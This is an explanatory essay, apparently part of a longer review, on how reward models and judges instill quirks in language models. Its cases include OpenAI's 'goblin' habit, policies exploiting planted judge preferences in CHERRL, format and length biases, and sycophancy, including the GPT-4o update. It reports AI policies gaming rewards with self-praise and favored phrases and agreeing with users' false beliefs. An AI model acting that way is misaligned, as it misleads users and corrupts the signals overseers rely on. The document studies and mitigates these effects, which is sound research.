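OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to search the rewards for the cause. Codex compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. A reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This comparison estimates the sign of the covariance in Shapira and colleagues' formula, because it shows whether answers with the word tend to score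 higher than other answers to the same prompt. OpenAI has not published how much higher these answers scored.

OpenAI also does not disclose what produced the reward or, if it was a model, how large it was. The incident therefore shows a quirk growing because a reward favored it, but it is not evidence about small judges specifically.

The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, but when OpenAI tracked the two words through training, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. The same proportional increase can be obvious in Nerdy answers and hard to notice elsewhere. For example, if "goblin" started in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of the rest, a tenfold increase would bring it to 10% and 0.1%.

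Among ChatGPT's users, the pattern varied more by personality. Northeastern University (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which mentions of goblins rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky and 453% under Cynical. They hardly changed under Professional and Efficient, so instructions to write in a businesslike style may have prevented the habit.

Reused training data gave the habit another way to spread. Developers often use a model's own answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The Nerdy reward favored a playful style, and because some playful answers mentioned goblins, the policy learned to mention them more often. Once such answers become fine-tuning examples, a model can learn the habit without any reward for it. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing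 "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins and other creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Removing a prompt is evidently not enough once the habit is in the model or its data. It's unclear from GPT-5.5 whether the reward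 or the reused answers mattered more, because its training may have included both.

### Whether a habit stays with its prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in a controlled setting. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to show one of four habits. One of these, using the word "goblin" in every answer, was inspired by the incident. Each model learned its habit under one of 15 system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message), which gave 120 trained models. The models learned by imitating examples, so there was no judge.

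Before training, the team measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default state. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt and compared its average internal activity with the average under no special prompt. The further a prompt moved the model, the more the habit learned under it stayed limited to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for the 4B model and 0.59 for the 8B model, averaged over the four habits. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts. This suggests that a mild instruction about style does little to stop what a model learns under it from spreading.

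Their measure of containment can hide the kind of spread OpenAI saw. It is the habit's frequency under the training prompt minus its average frequency under other prompts. Models that learned the goblin habit under a playful prompt had a difference of 62 percentage points, which counts as well contained. But a habit that appears 80% of the time under the training prompt and 1% elsewhere would have a difference of 79 points, even if that 1% were a hundred times the original rate.

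Zhao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty as a remedy, which keeps the model's behavior under a reference prompt close to what it was before. In reinforcement learning runs where models had learned to exploit a flawed reward in 42% to 55% of cases, the penalty reduced that rate to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the models kept their gains in accuracy.

### Planting a preference in a judge

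OpenAI had to work backwards from the habit to the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead planted a known preference and watched what the policy did with it. Their system, CHERRL, uses two judges. One grades each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other only checks whether the answer has a chosen feature. The policy receives

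reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The team recorded the rubric score separately, so they could see when the reward rose but the rubric score did not. They also graded a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the rubric judge's by 0.095 on average.

The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained with GRPO, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, nearly seven times its size. Judge size matters less than usual in this experiment because the team chose the judge's preference. A much smaller judge could favor the same words or closing lines, but it would also make other mistakes that CHERRL doesn't reproduce.

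Wang and colleagues tested four preferences on prompts from HealthBench and VerInstruct, a collection of instructions with explicit constraints. The word preference rewarded "empower" and related words on VerInstruct, and closing phrases such as "feel free" on HealthBench. The tone preference rewarded blessings and other warm closings. The self-praise preference rewarded remarks about how well the answer met the request, and the format preference rewarded a fixed three-part structure.

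The policy exploited the planted preference in six of the eight settings, all except tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. In those six, the reward kept rising while the rubric score leveled off or fell.

The team dated the start of exploitation to the point when the average bonus reached 0.08 to 0.12, meaning roughly a fifth of all answers received it, and the feature appeared in 15% to 30% of the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of these thresholds and took the most common result as the onset. The table also gives the earliest and latest results.

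| Prompts | Preference | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

### Why some preferences take longer to find

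Wang and colleagues call the speed with which a policy finds a preference its discoverability. They explain it by how often the feature occurs in good answers, which they measure with an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the feature among good answers / odds of the feature among other answers

A good answer here has a rubric score above 0.5. The data come from the first 60 steps, before any of the onsets. Suppose 8 of 100 good answers contain self-praise, compared with 14 of 100 other answers. The odds of self-praise are then 8/92 (0.087) for good answers and 14/86 (0.163) for the others. Their ratio is 0.53, the value in the table for self-praise on VerInstruct. A ratio above 1 would mean that the feature is more common in good answers, so training would reinforce it even without a bonus.

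Within each set of prompts, the preferences with lower odds ratios took longer to appear. If the order were random, both sets would show this pattern one time in 36. The pattern doesn't hold across the two sets, because the preference for particular words on VerInstruct had the highest odds ratio but appeared later than the preferences for words and tone on HealthBench.

The covariance formula suggests that co-occurrence is only part of the explanation. Let p be the feature's frequency, and let D be the average rubric score of answers with the feature minus that of answers without it. The covariance between the feature and the reward is then

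p × (1 − p) × (0.5 + D)

A feature that tends to occur in worse answers has a negative D. If answers with self-praise scored 0.1 lower, their total advantage would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and in the idealized model the policy would take about 25% longer to reach the same frequency of self-praise. But self-praise took four to seven times as long to appear as the preferred words or tone did.

A low starting frequency can cause a longer delay. In the same model, reaching 20% takes 2.4 times as long from 0.01% as from 1%, and in a real run the policy may take many steps to write even one example. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity explains why two settings showed no exploitation, since warm closings are unusual in VerInstruct answers and rigid layouts are unusual in medical ones. They also note that the policy already used the favored words on VerInstruct before it began to exploit them, which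 fits the early onset there. Frequency and co-occurrence probably both matter, and a later section on exposure covers how frequency combines with a judge's errors.

The odds ratio may also partly reflect the process it is supposed to predict. If rubric scores and the feature's frequency both rise during the first 60 steps, pooling those steps makes the two look related even if they are unrelated at any single step. For words on HealthBench, the ratio rose from 0.78 over the first 30 steps to 0.91 over the first 60. For format on VerInstruct, it fell from 1.01 to 0.86. These shifts are about as large as most differences between preferences in the table, except those involving self-praise, which has much lower ratios.

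A larger bonus led to earlier exploitation, but not in proportion to its size. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for the word preference on HealthBench, and from step 316 to step 262 for the format preference on VerInstruct. GRPO's rescaling probably explains much of this lack of proportionality, because it removes most of the effect of a bonus's size when answers otherwise score alike.

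### How fast a preference spreads once found

Exploitability, the other measure, is how quickly the feature spreads after onset. In five of the six runs, its frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The format run was much slower, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Words on HealthBench took only 18 to 29 steps to go from 20% to 60%.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues directly asked the untrained policy 300 times for each feature. It produced the favored words every time, the tone in 98.7% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the format in only 66%. They conclude that a feature spreads more slowly if the policy has trouble producing it.

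This is plausible, but only one run showed slow growth. A model that manages the structure in two thirds of its attempts can also go well beyond 30%. Growth may also have been slow because VerInstruct's prompts set their own constraints, which a fixed three-part structure may violate. If ability was the main limit, a larger policy should adopt the format faster, but the team trained only the 4B model.

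The planted preferences also hurt the policy's performance. Training on HealthBench without a bonus raised the policy's score there from 42.8 to 47.4. The score reached only 44.4 with a bonus for words and 43.2 with a bonus for tone, and it fell to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. For the policies trained on VerInstruct, the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 31.7 to 33.3 without a bonus but fell to 27.3 with the bonus for words or format and to 23.7 with the bonus for self-praise. In both settings, self-praise took the longest to appear and lowered the score most.

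A general benchmark can miss this damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares chat answers, the VerInstruct policy with the self-praise habit scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus and 10.3 for the original model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences they planted.

### Finding a quirk nobody planted

A growing preference for a word or phrase becomes visible only when someone compares answers from different stages of training, because one mention of a goblin or one invitation to "feel free" to ask more questions looks harmless. Wang and colleagues built an agent to make this comparison. It reads prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards from a training log, but it can't see the bonus or the separate rubric score. It looks for a feature that is more common in late answers than in early ones, then narrows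 down when the increase began.

Using Qwen3.5-plus, the agent placed the onset within the reference range in four of the six runs and five or six steps too early in the other two. Checking a run cost about $0.05. A simpler monitor that used the same model but looked at each sampled step separately raised no alerts in the three HealthBench runs.

The agent was better at identifying when a quirk appeared than what the quirk was. It labeled the "feel free" habit as inflated length and the warm closings as padding, although its evidence for the first label included the phrase "feel free". A developer who acted only on that label might have penalized long answers and left the habit in place. OpenAI's audit avoided this problem because a researcher had already noticed the words, which made it possible to search for them directly.

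### How a judge acquires a taste for lists

CHERRL starts with the preference already in place, whereas *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examines how judges acquire one. It first tested several existing judges on pairs of answers that differed only in one kind of formatting, with 200 pairs for each kind. An unbiased judge would choose the formatted answer about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose it in 89.5% of pairs for bold text, 86.8% for emojis and 75.8% for lists, counting each tie as half.

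Smaller judges also had strong preferences, but not always the same ones. Two 8B judges both favored bold text in more than 95% of pairs, but one favored emojis in 97% of pairs and the other in only 15%. The same policy could learn to use more emojis or fewer, depending on which of these two judges it was trained against.

People share some of these preferences. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of a public chatbot site, 39% of the preferred answers contained lists, compared with 32% of the rejected ones. People also tended to prefer longer answers (see the later section on length). GPT-4 generally showed stronger format preferences than people did, and it preferred answers with emojis, which people did not.

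The team tested how little data it takes to create such a preference by training 8B reward models on UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers with GPT-4 scores. They deleted the examples that contained bold text or lists, then added back a few pairs in which the formatted answer always won. With no added pairs, the reward model favored lists in 51% of test pairs. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data (at most about a hundred examples) and to 77.5% at 0.7%. For bold text, 0.7% raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

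The added pairs probably had so much effect because nothing in the remaining data contradicted them. A judge trained on ordinary data would also see formatted answers that lost, so the same number of pairs might change it less. The 57.5% for bold text without added pairs shows that deleting formatted examples doesn't guarantee a neutral judge. The underlying language model may have favored bold text before the team trained it as a judge.

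*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a reward model cannot separate a quirk from quality when the two occur together in its training data. Real preference data rarely contains pairs that differ only in formatting.

### From the judge's taste to the policy's habit

Zhang and colleagues then used these judges to select answers from 8B policies and to train those policies, which were the same size as the judges. For the main training runs, they chose a judge in whose data 0.7% of pairs favored bold text and 1.4% favored lists. It preferred bold text in 83% of test pairs and lists in 80%.

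They compared three training methods. In offline DPO, the starting policy wrote all the answers, and the team trained on the judge's choices among them. In iterative DPO, they split the same prompts into three rounds, and the latest policy wrote new answers for each. PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older reinforcement learning method, also scores new answers throughout training.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
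|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

Methods that scored new answers during training amplified the formats more, as the S-curve from the first section would predict. Fewer than one in 200 answers from the starting policy used bold text, so offline DPO had few examples to learn from. After one round of iterative DPO, the policy used bold text more often, which gave the judge more chances to reward it in the next round. The first round, with 20,000 prompts, produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did with 60,000. Repeated scoring of new answers therefore mattered more than the number of prompts.

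The judge preferred bold text about as consistently as it preferred lists, but iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 100 and the odds of lists by only 3.4. One reason may be that a format's growth depends on how many points it adds to the judge's score, and two formats can win equally often while adding different numbers of points. Lists also suit only some questions, which may limit how far they spread.

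These policies did improve in other ways. Iterative DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that corrects for length, from 10.2% to 33.1%, and accuracy on school mathematics rose slightly. Part of the AlpacaEval 2 gain may come from the formatting, since GPT-4 judges the responses and the correction covers only length.

The use of bold text can grow strongly even without the added pairs. Another research team used iterative DPO on the same starting model with a judge that no one had deliberately biased, and 41.5% of the resulting model's answers contained bold text. Ordinary preference data can evidently affect a model at least as much as a small planted bias.

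Best-of-n sampling had a milder effect. Zhang and colleagues used it with the biased judge, with n up to 256, on a policy that already used formatting often. The share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. A judge that always ranked bold answers first would have pushed the bold share close to 100%, so most choices must have depended on the content of the answers. Both formats also became more common with the judge that had no added pairs.

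### Removing a format preference from a judge

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a judge by deleting every pair with bold text or lists from the full training set, but this removed 57% of the pairs, and the judge became less accurate. They instead trained a judge with two outputs that together explain the preference labels. An extra term in the training objective pushes one output to follow the amount of formatting and the other to be uncorrelated with it, so the second output can serve as a measure of quality.

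Bold text appears in so few examples that the correlation often couldn't be computed within a batch. The team therefore grouped the pairs that contained formatting into their own batches and applied the extra term only to those. The judge's preference for bold text then fell from 89% to 50.5% and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with almost no loss of accuracy on a standard test of reward models.

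The method works only for features that a developer has thought to count, and few would have thought to count mentions of goblins. Zhang and colleagues used the corrected judge to rank existing models but did not train a policy against it, so it is unknown whether the small remaining preference would still grow under heavy training.

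## Agreement with the user

A short program can count goblins or bulleted lists, but it can't tell whether an answer agrees with the user too readily, because that depends on whether the user is right. Researchers call it sycophancy when an answer agrees with a user's false belief, whether the user states the belief openly ("I think the answer is Paris") or only implies it in the wording of a question.

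Shapira and colleagues trace a preference for agreement from human raters to the judge trained on their comparisons, and then to the policy. The preference can reverse at either step, so knowing what raters prefer isn't enough to predict what the policy will do.

### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labeled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and the crowdworkers also tended to favor truthful answers.

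The regression didn't show whether raters still favored agreement when the user was wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked this by grading the validity of users' claims in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public site vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

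Much of this agreement was appropriate. In HH-RLHF, the margin was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 for invalid claims about morals or relationships. For these invalid claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether raters reward unwarranted agreement therefore depends heavily on who they are and what they are asked to do.

Even reasonable ratings can produce a biased judge. If users are usually right, the better answer usually agrees with them, so a reward model may learn to favor agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a judge on the data to test it.

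### From comparisons to a reward gap

On a prompt in which the user is wrong, some of the starting policy's answers agree with the user and others correct the user. The mean reward gap for that prompt is the judge's average score for the agreeing answers minus its average score for the correcting ones. By the covariance formula in the first section, light training pressure makes agreement more common if the gap is positive and rarer if it is negative.

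The gap comes from the raters' choices in mixed pairs, where one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If raters prefer the agreeing answer with probability P, the matching score difference in the Bradley-Terry model is the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias statistic as the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs. They prove that this average equals the mean reward gap if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the judge learns them perfectly.

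Averaging log-odds gives lopsided comparisons extra weight. A 60% preference contributes 0.41, while a 99% preference contributes 4.60. A judge can therefore favor agreement on average even if raters usually prefer to see the user corrected. In this invented example, one agreeing answer competes with four equally common corrections:

| Correcting answer | Chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer | Log-odds |
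|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation | 25% | −1.10 |
| Brief explanation | 30% | −0.85 |
| Rambling explanation | 35% | −0.62 |
| "No, that's wrong." | 99% | +4.60 |
| Average | 47% | +0.51 |

The agreeing answer loses to three of the four corrections and wins less than half of all comparisons, but the judge scores it 0.51 above the average correction. The whole effect comes from the curt correction, which raters almost never choose.

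In this example, the positive gap does little harm. Training soon makes the curt correction rare, and the other corrections all score above the agreeing answer. In the idealized model, the odds of agreement rise by less than 3% and then fall, and at β = 1 they are 44% lower than at the start.

The opposite case is more worrying. Shapira and colleagues prove that raters can prefer agreement in nearly all mixed pairs and still produce a judge with a negative gap, because a few agreeing answers lose by very wide margins. Reversing the table gives a mild version, in which agreement wins 53% of comparisons but has a gap of −0.51. Training removes the one terrible agreeing answer and keeps the rest, so at β = 1 the odds of agreement are 80% higher than at the start, despite the negative gap.

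The statistic is also hard to estimate from real comparisons. Moving from a 95% to a 99% preference changes the log-odds from 2.9 to 4.6, and a dataset with one label per pair can't distinguish the two. Real choices also don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the statistic is +0.32 but the best-fitting judge has a gap of −0.07. They also prove how large the statistic must be to guarantee a positive gap. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the judge's predictions are off by two percentage points on average, the statistic must exceed 0.22. It is easier to measure the gap directly by scoring answers with the judge, as they did in their experiments.

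### Testing judges with false beliefs

The team took questions from factual tests such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a user's opinion. The user either tentatively suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer by asking whether it is sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate and correct any mistake. Three public reward models, with about 0.4B, 3B and 7B parameters, scored the answers.

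Responses that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. It was similar for all three judges, so using a larger judge did not reduce it, at least up to 7B.

Shapira and colleagues then split the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative and applied best-of-n sampling to an 8B policy. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on the positive-gap prompts and less often on the negative-gap prompts. The gaps were measured on another model's answers, written under special instructions, but they still predicted which way agreement would move in this policy's ordinary answers. A public PPO-trained version of the policy was also more sycophantic than the original, although this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the three judges.

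The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than the figure of 30% to 40%. Instructions to support the user may also produce a warmer or more confident style, and the team didn't control for length or tone. Agreement wasn't always a mistake, because the user suggests the correct answer in one prompt template, and one question asks for the model's favorite color, which has no correct answer.

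A judge's average bias can be misleading because the same judge may reward agreement on some prompts and penalize it on others. Suppose a judge gives agreement a bonus of 1 on 35% of prompts and a penalty of 1 on the other 65%. Its average bias is −0.3, so it appears to discourage sycophancy. If the policy starts by agreeing half the time on every prompt, training with β = 3 lowers overall agreement from 50% to 36%, but raises it to 95% on the prompts with a bonus.

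The gap also depends on how the policy writes its corrections. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers had an advantage because the team used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. Even so, the results suggest that training against the same judge could reduce sycophancy in a policy that explains its corrections and increase it in one that doesn't.

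Optimizing against this judge had mixed effects. Best-of-n sampling made a version of Claude 1.3 less likely to adopt a user's suggested answer or repeat a user's mistake. But Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and slant its feedback toward their opinions during reinforcement learning. Anthropic has not published the sizes of these models.

### Certain policies and rare high scores

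As with any property, light training changes the rate of agreement less if that rate starts out very low or very high. The same reward gap shifts the rate about 25 times as much in a policy that starts at 50% as in one that starts at 1%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy confident in its own knowledge barely changes.

But the policy has to stay confident after reading the user's opinion. Sharma and colleagues found that tentatively suggesting a wrong answer could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 27%. A policy that reliably answers a neutral question may therefore become less confident once the user suggests something else, and the judge's preference can then influence which answer the policy learns to give.

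GRPO also has trouble correcting a bad habit when the policy almost always shows it. When users challenged Claude 1.3's answers, it wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If a policy gives in 98% of the time on a single prompt, 85% of GRPO groups of eight contain no response that keeps the original answer. In those groups, even a judge that strongly prefers such responses has none to reward.

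The first section showed that a few very high scores can reverse the direction of an effect under strong pressure. This can also happen in best-of-n as n grows. Suppose a policy agrees with the user half the time and every agreeing answer scores 1. Corrections score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 5. Agreeing answers score 0.95 higher on average than corrections. Best-of-16 raises agreement from 50% to 92%, because 16 samples seldom include one of the excellent corrections. A thousand samples nearly always include one, so best-of-1,000 lowers agreement to 0.7%. A test with a small n would therefore wrongly predict that a much stronger run increases agreement.

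### When the rubric asks for agreement

A prompted judge's instructions can make it favor agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed especially likely to make a judge reward agreement. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy. The social harmony rubric still favored answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposing rubric, which typically put accuracy or honest criticism first.

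The team used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B separately on each rubric, with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Because the judge was far larger than the policy, the experiment shows the effect of the instructions rather than of a weak judge. A separate grader then measured how often each policy failed to challenge a claim that needed correction.

After 10 steps, policies trained on the agreeable rubrics failed in this way 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The difference grew to 1.07 points by step 250, 1.66 by step 500 and 2.95 by step 1,000. By then, the policies trained on the agreeable rubrics failed more often for all 20 values. Their average failure rate was 39.9%, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts and 37.9% for a neutral rubric.

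The effect is small for rubrics that ask for agreement so openly, but it was still growing when training ended. Its growth may have been slowed by the training prompts, which came from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, where agreement is often appropriate. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. A developer would therefore need to read how each rubric defines its value, since a rubric can ask for kindness without discouraging corrections.

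### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

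OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

This can happen because the mean reward gap of a combined reward is the weighted sum of its signals' gaps. Suppose the main signal has a gap of −0.2 and user feedback has a gap of +0.6. If feedback has 20% of the weight, the total is −0.04, and training reduces agreement. At 30%, the total is +0.04, and training increases it. OpenAI has not published the actual weights or the sizes of any models that produced the rewards.

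Shapira and colleagues conjecture that judges become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because that person is likely to hold any mistaken belief the prompt expresses. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from users rating answers to their own prompts. The incident fits the conjecture but can't confirm it, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The small share of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. A/B tests rely partly on thumbs ratings, so they shared a source of bias with the new reward. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the A/B results and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed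 to blocking launches over behavior problems even when A/B results look good.

OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured a similar effect in 14 models, where placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. Tests without personal context may therefore miss some sycophancy.

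### A penalty for agreement

If developers can't remove the bias from the comparisons, they can subtract a penalty λ from the judge's score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over the starting policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over its correcting answers. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, and the penalty multiplies them by exp(−βλ). The two effects cancel when

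λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and no penalty is needed. Under light pressure, λ is close to the mean reward gap. This penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy. It doesn't change the relative probabilities among the agreeing answers or among the corrections.

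The penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy but doesn't remove what is already there. Calculating λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work for new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single value that keeps average agreement constant. Agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. Developers also need to know when the user is wrong, or the penalty will discourage agreement with users who are right.

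Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had tested a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a probe to detect sycophancy from the activations of a 13B reward model and subtracted the probe's output from the reward. A 7B policy then gave feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. As n rose to 32, best-of-n sampling with the original judge made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely, while sampling with the penalized judge made it follow that opinion less closely.

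The detector's errors would matter more under reinforcement learning. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make mistakes, because users often imply their beliefs rather than state them, and a neutral answer can look much like mild endorsement. Once the detector affects the reward, it acts as a second judge, and training favors answers that agree with the user in ways it misses.

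In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) used an agreement penalty as one of five reward terms in GRPO. Most of the reward came from a language model that estimated whether one text supports or contradicts another. This model had about 0.2B parameters, far fewer than policies such as Mistral-7B. The team also penalized noncommittal wording, because a policy could otherwise earn a moderate reward without taking a position. Without further safeguards, the policy still drifted toward short, hedged answers, averaging fewer than 60 tokens by step 400. Penalizing one property can shift the pressure to another, as the next section shows for length.

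Mohsin and colleagues prevented this collapse by first fine-tuning the policy on example answers and by using a KL weight of 0.2, or β = 5. Sycophancy then fell in all five models they trained. Their main measures relied on the same small model that provided the reward, so they could miss agreement that this model failed to recognize. But the policies also improved on SycophancyEval, a separate test by Sharma and colleagues, where one kind of sycophancy fell by up to 17 points.

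## Length, and what happens when it is penalized

Length is easy to penalize by subtracting points for each token. But long answers also differ from short ones in other ways, such as how much they explain and how many caveats they include. A length penalty can change those properties too, and can leave the policy worse than training against the judge without the penalty would.

### A slight skew in the data

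In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the gain from preference training came from longer answers. They trained 7B policies with PPO against reward models of the same size, using three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to open questions, Stack uses votes from technical question sites, and RLCD pairs answers that a language model wrote under helpful and unhelpful instructions. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

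To separate length from other improvements, the team compared the reward before and after training among answers of similar length. Gains at equal length made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit. The rest came from writing longer answers. The 2% is rough, because few WebGPT answers after training were as short as those before it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the share was still only 15%.

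The team then replaced the judge with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. Language models acting as graders preferred the resulting policy to the untrained one in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained against the real judge. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. Any preference the graders may have for long answers can't fully explain these results, because taking the longest of eight answers from the untrained policy produced even longer text but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons on the two datasets. Training for length must therefore have changed other properties of the answers too, perhaps making them more descriptive.

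The preference data was only slightly skewed toward length. The longer answer won 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the judge's score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD, so the least skewed dataset produced the strongest correlation. Singhal and colleagues found that the judges learned little from most pairs, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. Even a small bonus for length can dominate a judge's scores if the judge has learned little else.

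Balancing the judge's training data by length helped on only one dataset, Stack. There, the policy trained with the balanced judge wrote shorter answers than the untrained policy, and the graders preferred them to the ordinary PPO policy's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing left the judge barely better than chance, and on RLCD it hardly reduced the correlation between length and reward. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward worked worse. With the penalty, training did not raise the reward at all on two of the three datasets.

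### Where current judges stand

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, audited five public reward models: three recent ones from Skywork (two 8B and one 0.6B), a recent 8B model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older model built on DeBERTa.

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers of two lengths, averaging 171 and 477 words. A judge without length bias would choose each correct version over the wrong answer equally often. The DeBERTa model chose the long version far more often than the short one. Several of the newer models favored the short version and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

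All five judges also penalized uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the judges' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. If both answers were wrong, the judges chose the one without the hedge, although a hedged wrong answer does less harm. The order of the options in a question also changed the scores, by 2% to 28% between positions. Sycophancy persisted as well, with the models favoring a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases on questions they could otherwise judge correctly.

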